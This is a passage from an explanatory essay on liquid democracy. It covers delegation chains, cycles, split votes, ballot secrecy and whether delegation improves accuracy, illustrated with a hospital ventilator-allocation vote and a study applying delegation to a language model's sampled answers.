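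In practice, the choice is mostly between short chains and highly ranked proxies. Brill and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 voters in which about one in five cast a ballot. The longest chain averaged 23 steps under depth-first delegation and 3.4 under breadth-first. But the lowest-ranked choice used under breadth-first delegation was on average a voter's tenth, while Leximax rarely went far beyond the second. MinSum fell in between, with an average longest chain of 5.5 steps and a lowest choice of about the fifth. Results were similar on a network of 63,731 Facebook users, though the lists of proxies were again simulated because Brill and colleagues knew of no real data on ranked delegation. For a hospital, short chains probably matter more, because a nurse may know her proxy and perhaps her proxy's proxy but is unlikely to know the twentieth person in the chain.

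### Splitting a vote

Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin avoid their own impossibility result by allowing a vote to be divided. They study the random walk rule, an idea credited to the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The rule can be pictured as a token that starts with a delegating voter and moves at random to one of the proxies on that voter's list. The probability of moving to the *k*th choice is proportional to ε*ᵏ*, where ε is a very small number. The token therefore nearly always moves to a first choice, and in a cycle it may go round many times before it takes a second choice and leaves. As ε shrinks towards zero, the probability of ending with each person who cast a ballot approaches a fixed value, which is the fraction of the vote that person receives.

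In the example, the token is equally likely to leave the cycle from 5, 6 or 7. Two of these exits lead to voter 1 and one leads to voter 8, so each of the three votes goes two-thirds to A and one-third to B. A wins five to three, and no order of priority is needed. The process is a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current position. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin proved that it gives the same fractions as averaging all the tied Borda branchings, and that it meets versions of all three conditions adapted to divided votes.

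People can also split their votes deliberately. Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues (2025), in *Propagational Proxy Voting*, let each voter divide a vote among alternatives and other people, and tested the method on a budget question with 69 students. Suppose voter 8 gives half a vote to B and half to 9, while 9 has become unsure and gives half to A and half to 8. Let *x* be the part of 8's vote that ends with B, and *y* the same part of 9's. Then

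*x* = ½ + ½*y* and *y* = ½*x*,

so *x* is 2/3 and *y* is 1/3. Together, the two voters give one vote to each alternative. For any number of voters, let the matrix *Q* hold the fractions that they pass to one another and *R* the fractions that they give to the alternatives. The final shares are (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix. This equals *R* + *QR* + *Q*²*R* and so on, the votes that arrive directly, after one delegation, after two, and so forth.

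A cycle does no harm here as long as part of each vote can leave it. If 8 and 9 delegated their whole votes to each other, the inverse would not exist and the votes would circulate forever. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation* (Bersetche, 2022) therefore removes a small share of a vote at every step, so votes caught in a cycle gradually lose their weight. With a share of 1%, a vote that passes through three delegations loses about 3% of its weight. People who keep changing proxies in response to one another may never settle, but Bersetche also proved that with any positive penalty, there is at least one arrangement in which nobody would want to change their own delegation if everyone else kept theirs.

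The drawback of the penalty is that people at the far end of a long chain count for slightly less than everyone else. LiquidFeedback's developers reject such discounts on the principle that every voter has exactly one vote. Bersetche himself also wants delegating to someone to have the same effect as copying how they divide their vote, but with a small penalty this is only approximately true.

### Different proxies for different questions

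Voters may trust different people on different subjects. LiquidFeedback lets them name a general proxy, another for a policy area and another for a single issue, and the most specific choice applies. A nurse could delegate most votes to a colleague, but votes on intensive care to a doctor.

This can go wrong when the questions are linked. Suppose, as before, that everyone agrees the system may reassign a ventilator if and only if survival chances should decide who gets one and withdrawal is permissible. The nurse delegates the principle about survival chances to a doctor, and the principle about withdrawal and the decision on reassignment to a lawyer.

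| | Survival chances should decide | Withdrawal is permissible | Reassign the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Nurse's ballot | Yes (from the doctor) | Yes (from the lawyer) | No (from the lawyer) |

Both proxies are consistent, but the nurse's ballot accepts the two principles and rejects what follows from them. The discursive dilemma, which earlier arose between voters, now arises within a single ballot. Christoff and Grossi note that voters could avoid this only by watching all their proxies and changing them whenever the answers conflict, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

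Their solution again treats delegation as copying. The nurse copies her proxies' answers only if they are all consistent with one another, and otherwise keeps her own. The check covers all the questions at once, so a single inconsistency stops her from copying any answers. A simpler method would be for the hospital to require one proxy for each group of linked questions, but it would need to know in advance which questions are linked. Neither method guarantees a consistent group decision, because the impossibility results for direct votes also apply to delegated votes that count equally.

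### Withdrawing a vote and keeping it secret

In the first example, where 5 and 6 delegated to 7 and 7 delegated to 1, 7 alone could have reversed the result by voting directly for B. The votes of 5 and 6 would have stayed with 7, and B would have won five to four.

In LiquidFeedback, voters can take back a vote by recalling the delegation, which ends it, or by voting directly, which suspends it for that decision only. Recalling makes sense if the voter no longer trusts the proxy. Because anyone along a chain may vote directly, long chains pass on fewer votes than they appear to. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* assumes for illustration that everyone has an even chance of voting directly. Voter 5's vote would then pass beyond voter 7 only a quarter of the time, when neither of them votes directly.

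The count might also lose fewer votes to cycles and absent proxies if it took into account how people switch between voting and delegating before the deadline. *As Time Goes By* (Markakis and Papasotiropoulos, 2023) proposes this approach, which would make more delegation chains possible.

Voter 7 has to know how voter 1 is voting to know when to step in. Ordinary elections keep citizens' ballots secret and make representatives' votes public, but in a liquid democracy one person can be both citizen and representative. Voter 1 casts a single ballot that counts as four votes, and has a claim to secrecy for their own vote but a duty to account for the three delegated to them. LiquidFeedback records votes under people's names, and some members of the German Pirate Party objected to this on data protection grounds.

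Cryptography can keep a voter's choice of proxy secret even when the proxy's votes are public. *Kite* (Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for online organisations in which members delegate, withdraw and delegate again without revealing whom they chose. The public record shows only that they delegated to someone. Proxies can vote publicly, which lets voters check on them, or privately. Each delegation takes between 7 and 167 seconds on an ordinary computer, depending on the level of privacy.

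Li and Pournaras object to keeping delegations permanently secret, because then nobody can audit how the delegation chains were followed. Their system hides everything until the count and publishes it afterwards. Each voter encrypts a list of proxies and a fallback ballot. The members of a committee each hold a piece of the key, so no small group of them can open a ballot early. After the deadline, the committee releases the pieces and anyone can repeat the count.

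The system also gives some protection against threats. A voter can submit the ballot that a bully demands, hand over proof, and then replace the ballot before the deadline. The bully can see that the voter submitted something else but not what it was. This fails if the bully insists on a single submission. And since everything becomes public after the count, a bully who knows the voter's pseudonym can then find out what the voter submitted.

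Sealing the ballots also makes withdrawal less useful, because voter 7 would not learn that voter 1 had voted for A until it was too late to withdraw. Proxies also don't know who has delegated to them until voting closes, so they can't consult those people before voting.

### When the decision cannot wait

As with direct votes, the hospital has to collect instructions in advance, because there is no time to vote or change proxies when a patient needs the ventilator at three in the morning. LiquidFeedback's general and area-wide delegations help somewhat, because they also cover issues that arise after the voter sets them up. But the person at the end of the chain may be asleep, so proxies would also have to file standing ballots.

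Following the chains would add little delay. The worst-case running time of Li and Pournaras's method grows with the square of the number of voters, but a hospital has few enough voters for this to be quick. The software could also update the voting weights whenever someone changed an instruction. Some safeguards, however, depend on people having time to act. LiquidFeedback's way of resolving cycles works only if somebody in the cycle votes. At three in the morning, voters 8 and 9 would have no vote counted unless they had filed fallback ballots or named other proxies. Sealed ballots would not work either, because the system must be able to read them at any moment. The hospital could hold sealed votes at intervals and use the latest result in between, but then voters could change nothing until the next round.

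Withdrawing a delegation after the decision can protect only later patients. A proxy might switch from B to A minutes before a case arrives, which would move other people's votes too. To prevent this, the hospital could delay such changes by a day and notify everyone whose vote would move, while letting withdrawals take effect at once. The system would then sometimes act on a proxy's opinion from the day before, which seems a minor drawback. It would also need to record whose ballot each vote followed, or 5 and 6 might never find out that their votes had gone to A.

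## Whether delegation makes decisions more accurate

Supporters of delegation expect delegated votes to end up with people who know more than the original voters. This is easiest to test on a question with a right answer. Suppose the hospital has decided that its system should save as many lives as possible, and must choose between two formulas for ranking patients. One formula will save more lives, but nobody yet knows which. A voter's competence is the probability that they pick that formula. Competence in this sense may not apply to whether the system should aim only at saving lives, because that is a question of value.

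### Nine voters and a specialist

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 explains why a crowd can do well on a question that has a correct answer. As described in Strnad's *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), the theorem assumes that there are two alternatives, one of them correct, and that voters judge independently of one another, each with the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows.

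If nine voters each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%. Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the nine had a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 27% of the time. Independence matters as much as the accuracy of each voter, because shared errors do not cancel out.

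Now suppose that a specialist has a competence of 0.7. If all nine voters delegate to her, the decision is right 70% of the time, compared with 73% if they vote themselves. She knows more than any of them, but delegating to her replaces nine independent opinions with one.

Delegating only some of the votes can do better. If the specialist is one of the nine and the other eight have a competence of 0.6, the results are:

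| Votes delegated to the specialist | Her voting weight | Probability of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 74.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 71.6% |
| 4 to 8 | 5 to 9 | 70.0% |

The first delegation raises accuracy slightly, but the second already lowers it. With four delegations, the specialist has a majority on her own, so the other ballots cannot change the result.

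The first delegation changes the result in only two situations. It helps if the specialist is right, the delegating voter is wrong and exactly three of the other seven are right. It hurts if the specialist is wrong, the delegating voter is right and exactly four of the other seven are right. Comparing the two probabilities shows that the delegation makes the group more accurate only if the specialist's odds of being right are greater than the square of the other voters' odds. Her odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which is just above the square of theirs, (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25. If the others had a competence of 0.61, even one delegation would make the group less accurate.

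### Why delegating upwards can still go wrong

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective*, asked whether any way of delegating is safe in general. In their model, each voter's neighbours in a social network are the people they know, and a voter approves any neighbour whose competence exceeds their own by at least a fixed margin, α. If α is 0.15 and Alice's competence is 0.6, she approves her neighbours Bob (0.8) and Carla (0.9) but not Evelyn (0.7) or Dean (0.5). Voters may delegate only to neighbours they approve, so every delegation passes a vote to someone more competent, and delegation cycles cannot occur.

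A delegation mechanism gives each voter a probability of voting directly and a probability of delegating to each neighbour they approve. It is local if these probabilities depend only on who the voter's neighbours are and which of them the voter approves. Local mechanisms fit the spirit of liquid democracy, in which people choose their proxies without central coordination.

The gain of a mechanism is the probability that it produces the correct decision, minus the same probability for a direct vote. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia make two demands:

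- **Positive gain:** for every large enough electorate, there is some network in which the gain exceeds a fixed positive amount.
- **Do no harm:** as the electorate grows, the largest possible loss in any network shrinks to zero.

The first demand does little more than rule out a mechanism that never delegates. The second allows losses in small groups.

The simplest case in which delegation makes decisions less accurate is a star network, where everyone knows one central voter and nobody else. The central voter is right with probability 4/5, and each of the others with probability 2/3. If everyone delegates to the central voter, the decision is right 80% of the time, however many voters there are. A direct vote is right about 88% of the time with nine voters, and almost always with thousands.

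A more cautious mechanism might not delegate when a voter approves only one person, but Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proved that no local mechanism can meet both demands. To have a positive gain, a mechanism must sometimes delegate, so for some *k* and *m*, a voter who approves *k* of their *m* neighbours must delegate with positive probability. A local mechanism has to treat every voter in that position alike. The proof therefore constructs a network in which a great many voters approve the same *k* people, and adds a large group of voters with no connections. It sets the competence of the unconnected group so that the decision is almost certainly right if everyone votes directly, but only with the help of the votes that the others would delegate. If all *k* proxies are wrong, the decision is wrong too. If each proxy has competence *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, however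 large the electorate. For two proxies with a competence of 0.8, the probability is 4%.

Ranking the approved neighbours by competence would not help, because the popular proxies in this network are all equally competent. The problem is that a popular proxy's mistake counts many times, and no voter can see how many others have chosen the same proxy.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia describe a mechanism called Greedy Cap, in which a central coordinator finds the person with the most approvals, delegates votes to that person up to a limit, sets everyone involved aside and repeats the process with the rest. It meets both requirements if nobody's competence is too close to 0 or 1, and if the limit rises with the number of voters, *n*, but more slowly than the square root of log *n*. That is very slow growth, since the square root of the natural logarithm of a million is only about 3.7. The theorem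 doesn't specify what limit a hospital should set, but it doesn't support a system in which one proxy casts hundreds of votes.

The condition on competence is also necessary. Suppose that all voters but two are either always right or always wrong, and that their votes split so that the group is right if at least one of the last two is right. These two have competences of 1/3 and 2/3. If they vote separately, the group is right with probability 7/9, but if the weaker one delegates to the stronger, this falls to 2/3.

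### Whether voters recognise who knows more

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, dispute Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia's assumption that people delegate only to more competent voters. Someone with a competence of 10% is wrong nine times in ten and may feel very sure of the wrong answer, so a proxy with a competence of 70% looks badly misinformed to them. Caragiannis and Micha assume instead that people delegate to someone who confirms their own intuition and seems more expert. Voters with a competence above one half then delegate to more competent people, while those below it delegate to people who are wrong even more often than they are.

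Caragiannis and Micha also found cases where natural local mechanisms do much worse than both a direct vote and a dictator, and others where delegating to less informed people considerably improves the result. A small example shows how the second can happen. A specialist with a competence of 0.7 holds two votes out of five, two nurses with competences of 0.65 hold one each, and the fifth voter wants to delegate. If the fifth vote goes to the specialist, she has a majority and the decision is right 70% of the time. If it goes to a nurse, any two of the three can outvote the third, and the decision is right 74% of the time. They also proved that finding the most accurate set of delegations is computationally hard, even for a coordinator who knows everyone's competence.

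Butterworth and Booth (2023) reply in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* that people choose proxies mainly by trust and reputation. They argue that voters make most delegations before the question arises, when they have no intuition about it for the proxy to confirm. A student who gets a mathematical question wrong would still delegate to the professor. Butterworth and Booth estimate that voters make 90% of delegations in advance and base most of the rest on trust too, so the critique would be relevant to about 1% of delegations.

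That estimate is weak because it extrapolates from the German Pirate Party's data, which do not distinguish standing delegations from others. About a tenth of the party's registered users remained active, and delegated votes reached about 80% of the total. Trust also does not guarantee competence. Butterworth and Booth concede that charlatans may win votes at first, but expect voters to identify them by reviewing past decisions. This works only where the results become visible, and a hospital that adopts one formula may never learn how many lives the other would have saved.

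On the other two points, Butterworth and Booth answer that limits on voting weight can prevent the harmful networks, and that the delegations need not be the best possible, as long as they still give the correct result. Both answers are reasonable, but the first accepts Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia's argument that delegation needs some central control. In *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, Zhang and Grossi (2021) instead let voters divide a vote among several proxies. This makes it possible to identify delegations that maximise the group's accuracy, which is not generally possible with whole votes.

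### Delegation that leans towards competence

The impossibility theorem rests on the worst network anyone can construct. Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, ask what happens in typical cases. They do without a social network, so that anyone may delegate to anyone, and draw each voter's competence at random from the same distribution. Delegation is random too, but competence influences it. Voters need not know how competent others are, as long as their choices lean the right way on average. The paper studies three versions:

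| Model | Who delegates | Whom they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone with the same probability | Any more competent voter, at random |
| Confidence-based | Less competent voters more often | Any voter, at random |
| General continuous | Everyone with the same probability | Any voter, but more competent ones more often |

Berinsky and colleagues proved that all three do no harm and can bring a gain, for any continuous distribution of competence. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the proof uses probabilistic versions of the two demands, which must hold for almost all random draws in a large electorate but may fail in rare ones.

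The proof requires that the largest voting weight's share of all votes shrink toward zero as the electorate grows, and that delegation raise the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed share of the electorate. Individual mistakes then average out, much as in the jury theorem. The gain can be substantial if average competence is just below one half before delegation and just above it afterwards, because a large electorate then goes from almost always wrong to almost always right.

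In the confidence-based model, voters pick their proxies without regard to competence, and delegation still helps because the more competent people keep their votes. The upward model was harder to analyse. Berinsky and colleagues add the voters one at a time, starting with the most competent. Each newcomer either votes directly or joins an existing group of delegated votes. The chance of joining a particular group is proportional to its size, so large groups tend to grow larger. The proof limits the largest group to the number of voters, *n*, raised to a power below 1. If half the voters delegate, that power has to be a little above 0.875, which for a million voters would still allow one person about 178,000 votes. Typical weights may be far lower than this upper limit, but the electorate may have to be very large before the theorem offers much protection. In the other two models, the largest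 weight grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

An earlier version of the paper, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (2021), by Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, contained only the theory. Berinsky and colleagues then tested its assumptions in six experiments with 168 people, in groups whose members already knew one another. For each of various topics, participants could answer a set of yes-or-no questions themselves or delegate the whole set to another participant without seeing the questions. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare direct voting with delegation using the same questions and people.

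Less competent participants delegated more often, and more competent ones were more likely to receive delegated votes. This supports the second and third models and counts against the fear that misinformed people mostly delegate to others who are even more misinformed. There is less evidence on whether delegation made decisions more accurate. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation was more likely than a direct vote to find the truth, but Mooers, Campbell and colleagues point out in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) that there were few data points and that delegation did not produce significantly more correct answers.

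### Coloured boxes and moving dots

Mooers and colleagues used an economic model in which voters all want the correct decision and consider how their own vote affects it. Some voters are known experts. The others know their own competence but not each other's, and their competence lies between one half and that of the experts. A delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert.

They proved that this model always has an equilibrium with some delegation that does better than a vote in which everyone takes part. If everyone voted, a person whose information was barely better than a coin toss would improve the outcome by delegating, so universal voting is not an equilibrium. But because all voters share the same goal, the best pattern of behaviour must be an equilibrium. It therefore includes some delegation and is strictly better than universal voting.

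The improvement is small. For their first experiment, Mooers and colleagues gave experts a competence of 0.7 and spread the others evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. They compared delegation with a second option, abstention, which also lets poorly informed people stand aside. The theory predicts these rates of correct decisions:

| | Groups of 5, with 1 expert | Groups of 15, with 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
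| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best equilibrium with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Share of non-experts who should delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Best equilibrium with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Share of non-experts who should abstain | 40% | 40% |

The experiment had 300 participants, mostly students. In each round, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box, sent each participant a message recommending one of the boxes, and stated the probability that the message was right. Experts had to vote. The other participants could vote or delegate in some sessions, and vote or abstain in the rest.

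People delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained about as often as predicted. Delegation produced fewer correct decisions than universal voting in three of four comparisons, while abstention did as well as universal voting or slightly better. None of these differences was statistically significant, because the methods usually chose the same box.

Mooers and colleagues simulated the experiment 100,000 times by forming new groups of participants drawn at random from their data, then compared the methods only on decisions where the two disagreed. In most simulations, universal voting was right more often than delegation, but usually by a modest margin. In groups of five, the most common result was that universal voting was right on 54% of the disputed decisions and delegation on 46%. For groups of that size, universal voting came out ahead in 85% of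 simulations of one version of the experiment but only 55% of simulations of the other.

Stating exact probabilities might have encouraged people to delegate, so Mooers and colleagues ran a second experiment without stated probabilities. They recruited 550 people online and showed each person 300 moving dots for one second. Most dots moved at random, but 3% or 5% drifted together to the left or right, and participants had to say which direction. Participants then chose whether to cast that answer as a vote or, in one half of the experiment, delegate and, in the other, abstain. The experts were the 20% of the group who had done best on the previous 40 tasks.

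Delegation was again much more common than abstention, more than twice as common in groups of five. This table shows how often universal voting did better than each alternative, in simulations of both experiments:

| Task and group size | Better than delegation | Better than abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes, 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots, 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, 15 | 97% | 69% |
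| Dots, 125 | 95% | 48% |

Delegating also had less potential to improve accuracy with the dots. In the groups of 5 and 15, experts were right 63% of the time and the others 58%. By the squared-odds test from the nine-voter example, a typical member of a group of five should have delegated only if the expert was right at least 66% of the time.

### Why the gain disappears

Mooers and colleagues prove that a good pattern of delegation exists, but voters have to find it themselves. In groups of five, the best pattern raises the group's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and requires only about the worst-informed fifth of voters to delegate. If the worst-informed half delegated instead, the group would be right 71.8% of the time, and almost all of that gain would be lost. In about one vote in ten, real participants also made the mistake of voting against the message they had received.

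Mooers and colleagues suggest that people compare themselves only with the expert. Someone with a competence of 0.55 who sees an expert with 0.7 would be right to delegate if the two of them were alone. In a group, the value of the expert's extra vote depends on how many others have delegated, which the voter cannot see. Each delegation gives everyone else less reason to delegate, so the participants' high rate was not a sensible response to each other's behaviour. But this can't be the full explanation, since delegation remained common with the dots, where nobody saw any probabilities.

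Even voters who reason perfectly can end up delegating too much. *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) proves that delegation has some equilibria that are better than the best ones under direct or representative democracy, and others that are worse. In some of the bad ones, a few people hold so many votes that no single voter can change the result by taking theirs back. The model also includes partisans, who support one alternative whatever the facts, and honest voters may delegate to them by mistake. Dhillon and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, because voters need only simple reasoning to find the good equilibrium if at least one truth-seeking voter is sufficiently well informed and everyone knows it.

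If voters delegate one at a time and can see every earlier delegation, much of the coordination problem should disappear. Dhillon and colleagues describe a model by Armstrong and Larson in which voters do this until no further delegation would help, so the group never becomes less accurate. But when Armstrong and Larson tested it with machine-learning classifiers as voters, even the best delegations did not significantly improve accuracy in small electorates.

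Berinsky and colleagues' theorem describes what happens as electorates grow without limit, and 125 people are too few for its result to hold. In the largest dots group, the 100 non-experts were right 55.5% of the time and the 25 experts 59%. If everyone votes, about 70 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. A majority requires 63, so the group is right about 92% of the time. If half the non-experts delegate, which is roughly what happened, and each expert ends up with three votes, the average rises to 72 correct votes. But the standard deviation also rises, to about 8, because an expert's mistake now produces three wrong votes, and the group's chance of being right falls to about 88%. With the same proportions and 12,500 voters, more than most hospitals could assemble for a decision about a formula, both methods would be right almost every time and the harm would vanish,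 consistent with the theorem.

Two features of the experiment may have made delegation look worse than it would be elsewhere. The participants were strangers who could not choose a particular expert, whereas a nurse may know which doctor has studied the formulas. Voting also took them almost no effort. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2019) starts from the premise that delegation spares people the effort of voting accurately. A nurse who has no time to read the evidence may be right only about half the time, in which case little information is lost when she delegates.

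Such a nurse could also abstain, and abstention did better than delegation in both of the experiments by Mooers and colleagues. Strnad reaches a similar conclusion in theory for online organisations whose members vote with tokens. Members who hold many votes can abstain with some of them, and he finds that this partial abstention works better than transferring votes to others, even if everyone can judge the quality of their own information perfectly. In the example of the nine hospital voters, if the specialist casts a full vote and the other eight cast slightly less than half a vote each, the group is right 76.0% of the time, just above the 75.9% that delegation can achieve. This is because the specialist gets about twice the influence of each other voter, while everyone's opinion still counts. However, Dhillon and colleagues note that delegation can do better than partial abstention in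 some circumstances.

### Delegation among a language model's answers

Delegation has produced a clearer gain in accuracy when the voters are drawn from a language model's answers. Developers often ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, replaced this majority vote with delegation. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, generate 128 answers to each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They divided the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight and treated each group as one voter, with its most common answer as that voter's choice.

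A group keeps most of its vote when its eight answers agree and passes most of it to other groups when they are scattered, favouring groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. The votes then circulate until they settle on answers, using the method of divided votes that Sakai and other colleagues earlier tested on students.

Delegation answered 42.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for majority voting. At least one of the 16 groups chose the correct answer on only 44.7% of questions, so no voting method could have corrected most of the remaining errors. On the 8,099 questions without near-unanimous agreement among the groups, delegation corrected the majority's answer 366 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 185 times.

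On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated lines of reasoning, while the six had reasoned in much the same way. More than half of the votes the ten delegated therefore went to the six, and the right answer won by 8.9 votes to 7.1.

Sakai and colleagues derived a formula for when this happens. Let a majority of *k* voters face a minority of *m*, with *n* voters in all. Let *r* be the ratio of the vote that a member of one side passes on to the vote they keep, and λ the share of the passed-on part that goes to the other side. The minority wins if

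*n*(*r*₁λ₁ − *r*₂λ₂) > *k* − *m*,

where 1 stands for the majority and 2 for the minority. For the philosophy question, the left side is 5.4 and the right side is 4. The formula treats all voters on one side as identical, which they are not, but it still predicted the winner for 96.5% of the disputed questions. It also gives a limited guarantee against harm. A majority of 12 to 4 cannot lose if its members keep at least two-thirds of their votes on average.

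The formula does not depend on which side is right. On one engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose a wrong one, but the wrong side was more consistent, so delegation made it win. The method works overall because consistency is a fairly good sign of accuracy for this model. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong group, the correct group is more consistent about 70% of the time. With the moving dots, by contrast, people's accuracy barely predicted whether they would delegate. The whole gain comes from the choice of how much of its vote each group keeps, so giving less weight to inconsistent groups might achieve much of it without delegation.

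## Delegating questions of value

Delegating to the specialist could make sense because one of the two formulas would save more lives. But much of the ventilator vote is about questions of value, such as whether a young patient has a stronger claim than an old one. People who know all the medical facts still disagree about these questions, and no later evidence will show who was right. In *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos use this distinction to sort existing research into models where voters delegate to uncover a truth and models where they delegate to have their preferences represented.

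### Facts and values on one ballot

A preference can depend on both facts and values. Suppose two nurses favour B, the rule that gives the ventilator to the youngest patient. The first favours it because she believes that the youngest patients gain the most years of life. If a doctor showed her that the hospital's youngest patients were often gravely ill already and gained fewer years than others, she would change her vote without changing her values. The second nurse believes that old people have already had their share of life, so survival statistics would not change her vote. If both make the doctor their proxy and the doctor votes for A, the rule that gives the ventilator to the patient most likely to survive, the doctor corrects the first nurse's mistake but overrides the second nurse's values.

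Green-Armytage builds this distinction into his model of delegation. Each voter has a true position, which they would choose if they knew everything relevant, and an error, which is the gap between that position and the ballot they would actually cast. In his example of tax reform, a voter may know how much economic growth she would give up for more equality without knowing which tax code would achieve that balance.

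The hospital could ask stakeholders how much survival and years of life should count, and leave the estimates for each patient to doctors. The second nurse could then use the doctor's knowledge without adopting the doctor's ethics. The estimates would still involve some value judgment, because a doctor must decide whether "survival" means leaving the hospital or living another year, and that choice favours some patients over others.

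### The nearest proxy

If the hospital doesn't split the question, a voter has to weigh a proxy's knowledge against how far the proxy's values are from her own. Green-Armytage assumes that she wants the ballot cast for her to be as close as possible to her true position, and he measures the loss by the square of the distance between the two.

In the earlier question of how many days a patient may keep the ventilator before doctors review the case, suppose a nurse's true position is 6 days. She knows little about recovery times, so her own answer would vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 3 days, and her expected loss from voting directly is 3², or 9. If a proxy's true position differs from hers by *d*, and the proxy's errors average zero with a standard deviation of *e*, her expected loss from delegating is *d*² + *e*². For a doctor who wants one day more than the nurse does and whose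 errors have a standard deviation of one day, the loss is 2, so the nurse should delegate. For a professor who makes no errors but wants 10 days, the loss is 16, so the nurse does better by voting directly.

*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) studies low turnout rather than voter error. In its model, voters know what they want, but only a few vote, and everyone else delegates to the active voter whose position is nearest their own. A result is good if it is close to what the whole population would have chosen, and this standard can be applied even if there is no right answer.

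Suppose seven stakeholders want a review after 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 days, and the hospital adopts the median. Only those who want 1, 2 and 7 days vote. The stakeholder who wants 5 days delegates to the voter who wants 7, because 7 is closer to 5 than 2 is. Those who want 6, 8 and 9 days also delegate to that voter.

| Who takes part | Positions counted | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All seven vote | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 |
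| Three vote, four abstain | 1, 2, 7 | 2 |
| Three vote, four delegate to the nearest | 1, 2, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 |

Delegation cuts the error from four days to one. Cohensius and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, delegation never increases the error of a median vote, because the result is always the position of the active voter closest to the true median. Everyone at or above the true median delegates to that voter or to someone higher, and everyone at or below it delegates to that voter or to someone lower. Each group holds at least half the votes, so the weighted median must be that voter's position.

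The advantage of delegation grows with turnout. If the active voters are a random sample of *n* people, the expected squared error shrinks roughly as 1/*n* without delegation and at least as fast as 1/*n*² with it. Cohensius and colleagues proved the faster rate for symmetric distributions of opinion and found it in simulations of other distributions. Ten times as many active voters would cut the error about tenfold without delegation and a hundredfold with it.

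They also considered lazy voters, who stay at home if their vote would not change the result. With delegation, the voters at 1 and 2 can stay at home, and the result is still 7. Without delegation, if ties go to the lower number, voters drop out and return until only the voter at 1 remains, and the review comes after one day.

Abstention did better than delegation in the experiments with boxes and moving dots. In this case, abstention leaves four people's values out of the count and changes the result from 6 days to 2. An uninformed voter's guess about a fact may be worth little to the group, but a vote on values is supposed to measure that voter's values too.

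### Distant and misread proxies

The guarantee holds for the median, but if the hospital took the mean instead, delegation could make the result less representative of the staff. Suppose the wishes of a large staff are spread evenly from 0 to 8 days, and the three active voters want 2, 2 and 8. Their mean is 4, which is also the mean for the whole staff. With delegation, everyone below 5 days chooses a voter at 2, everyone above 5 chooses the voter at 8, and the mean rises to 4.25. Cohensius and colleagues found that delegation still improves the mean on average when opinions are spread evenly.

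Even with the median, a stakeholder's nearest proxy may hold a very different view. If only the stakeholders at 1 and 2 vote, the other five all delegate to 2. The result is 2 days with six of the seven votes behind it, although five of the seven stakeholders want at least 5 days. Delegation makes this result look far more popular than it is, though it is no worse than if those two had voted without delegation.

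Voters can also misjudge a proxy's views. With three active voters, suppose the voters at 5 and 6 wrongly think the voter at 2 is closest to them. The counted positions become 1, 2, 2, 2, 7, 7 and 7, and the median falls back to 2. Green-Armytage warns that proxies who falsely convince many voters that they share a value may enact policies that the majority opposes. He suggests judging proxies by their past votes, their writings and speeches, or the advice of like-minded friends. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (2023) models proxies who advertise their ballots on several issues, so voters can compare them before choosing.

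Delegation chains can add to the distance between a voter's position and the ballot cast for her. Green-Armytage argues that when a proxy delegates further, the original voter gains on average, because the proxy does so only to get a more accurate ballot. A particular voter can still lose. Suppose the nurse at 6 days delegates to a doctor at 7 whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 days, which gives her an expected loss of 5. The doctor then delegates to a specialist who makes no errors and whose true position is 8.5. The doctor's expected loss falls from 4 to 2.25, but the nurse's rises to 6.25. If the specialist's position were 5.5 instead, the doctor would gain just as much and the nurse's loss would fall to 0.25. Chains therefore help when each step is as likely to move towards the voter's position as away from it, and do harm when specialists tend to differ from ordinary voters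 in the same direction.

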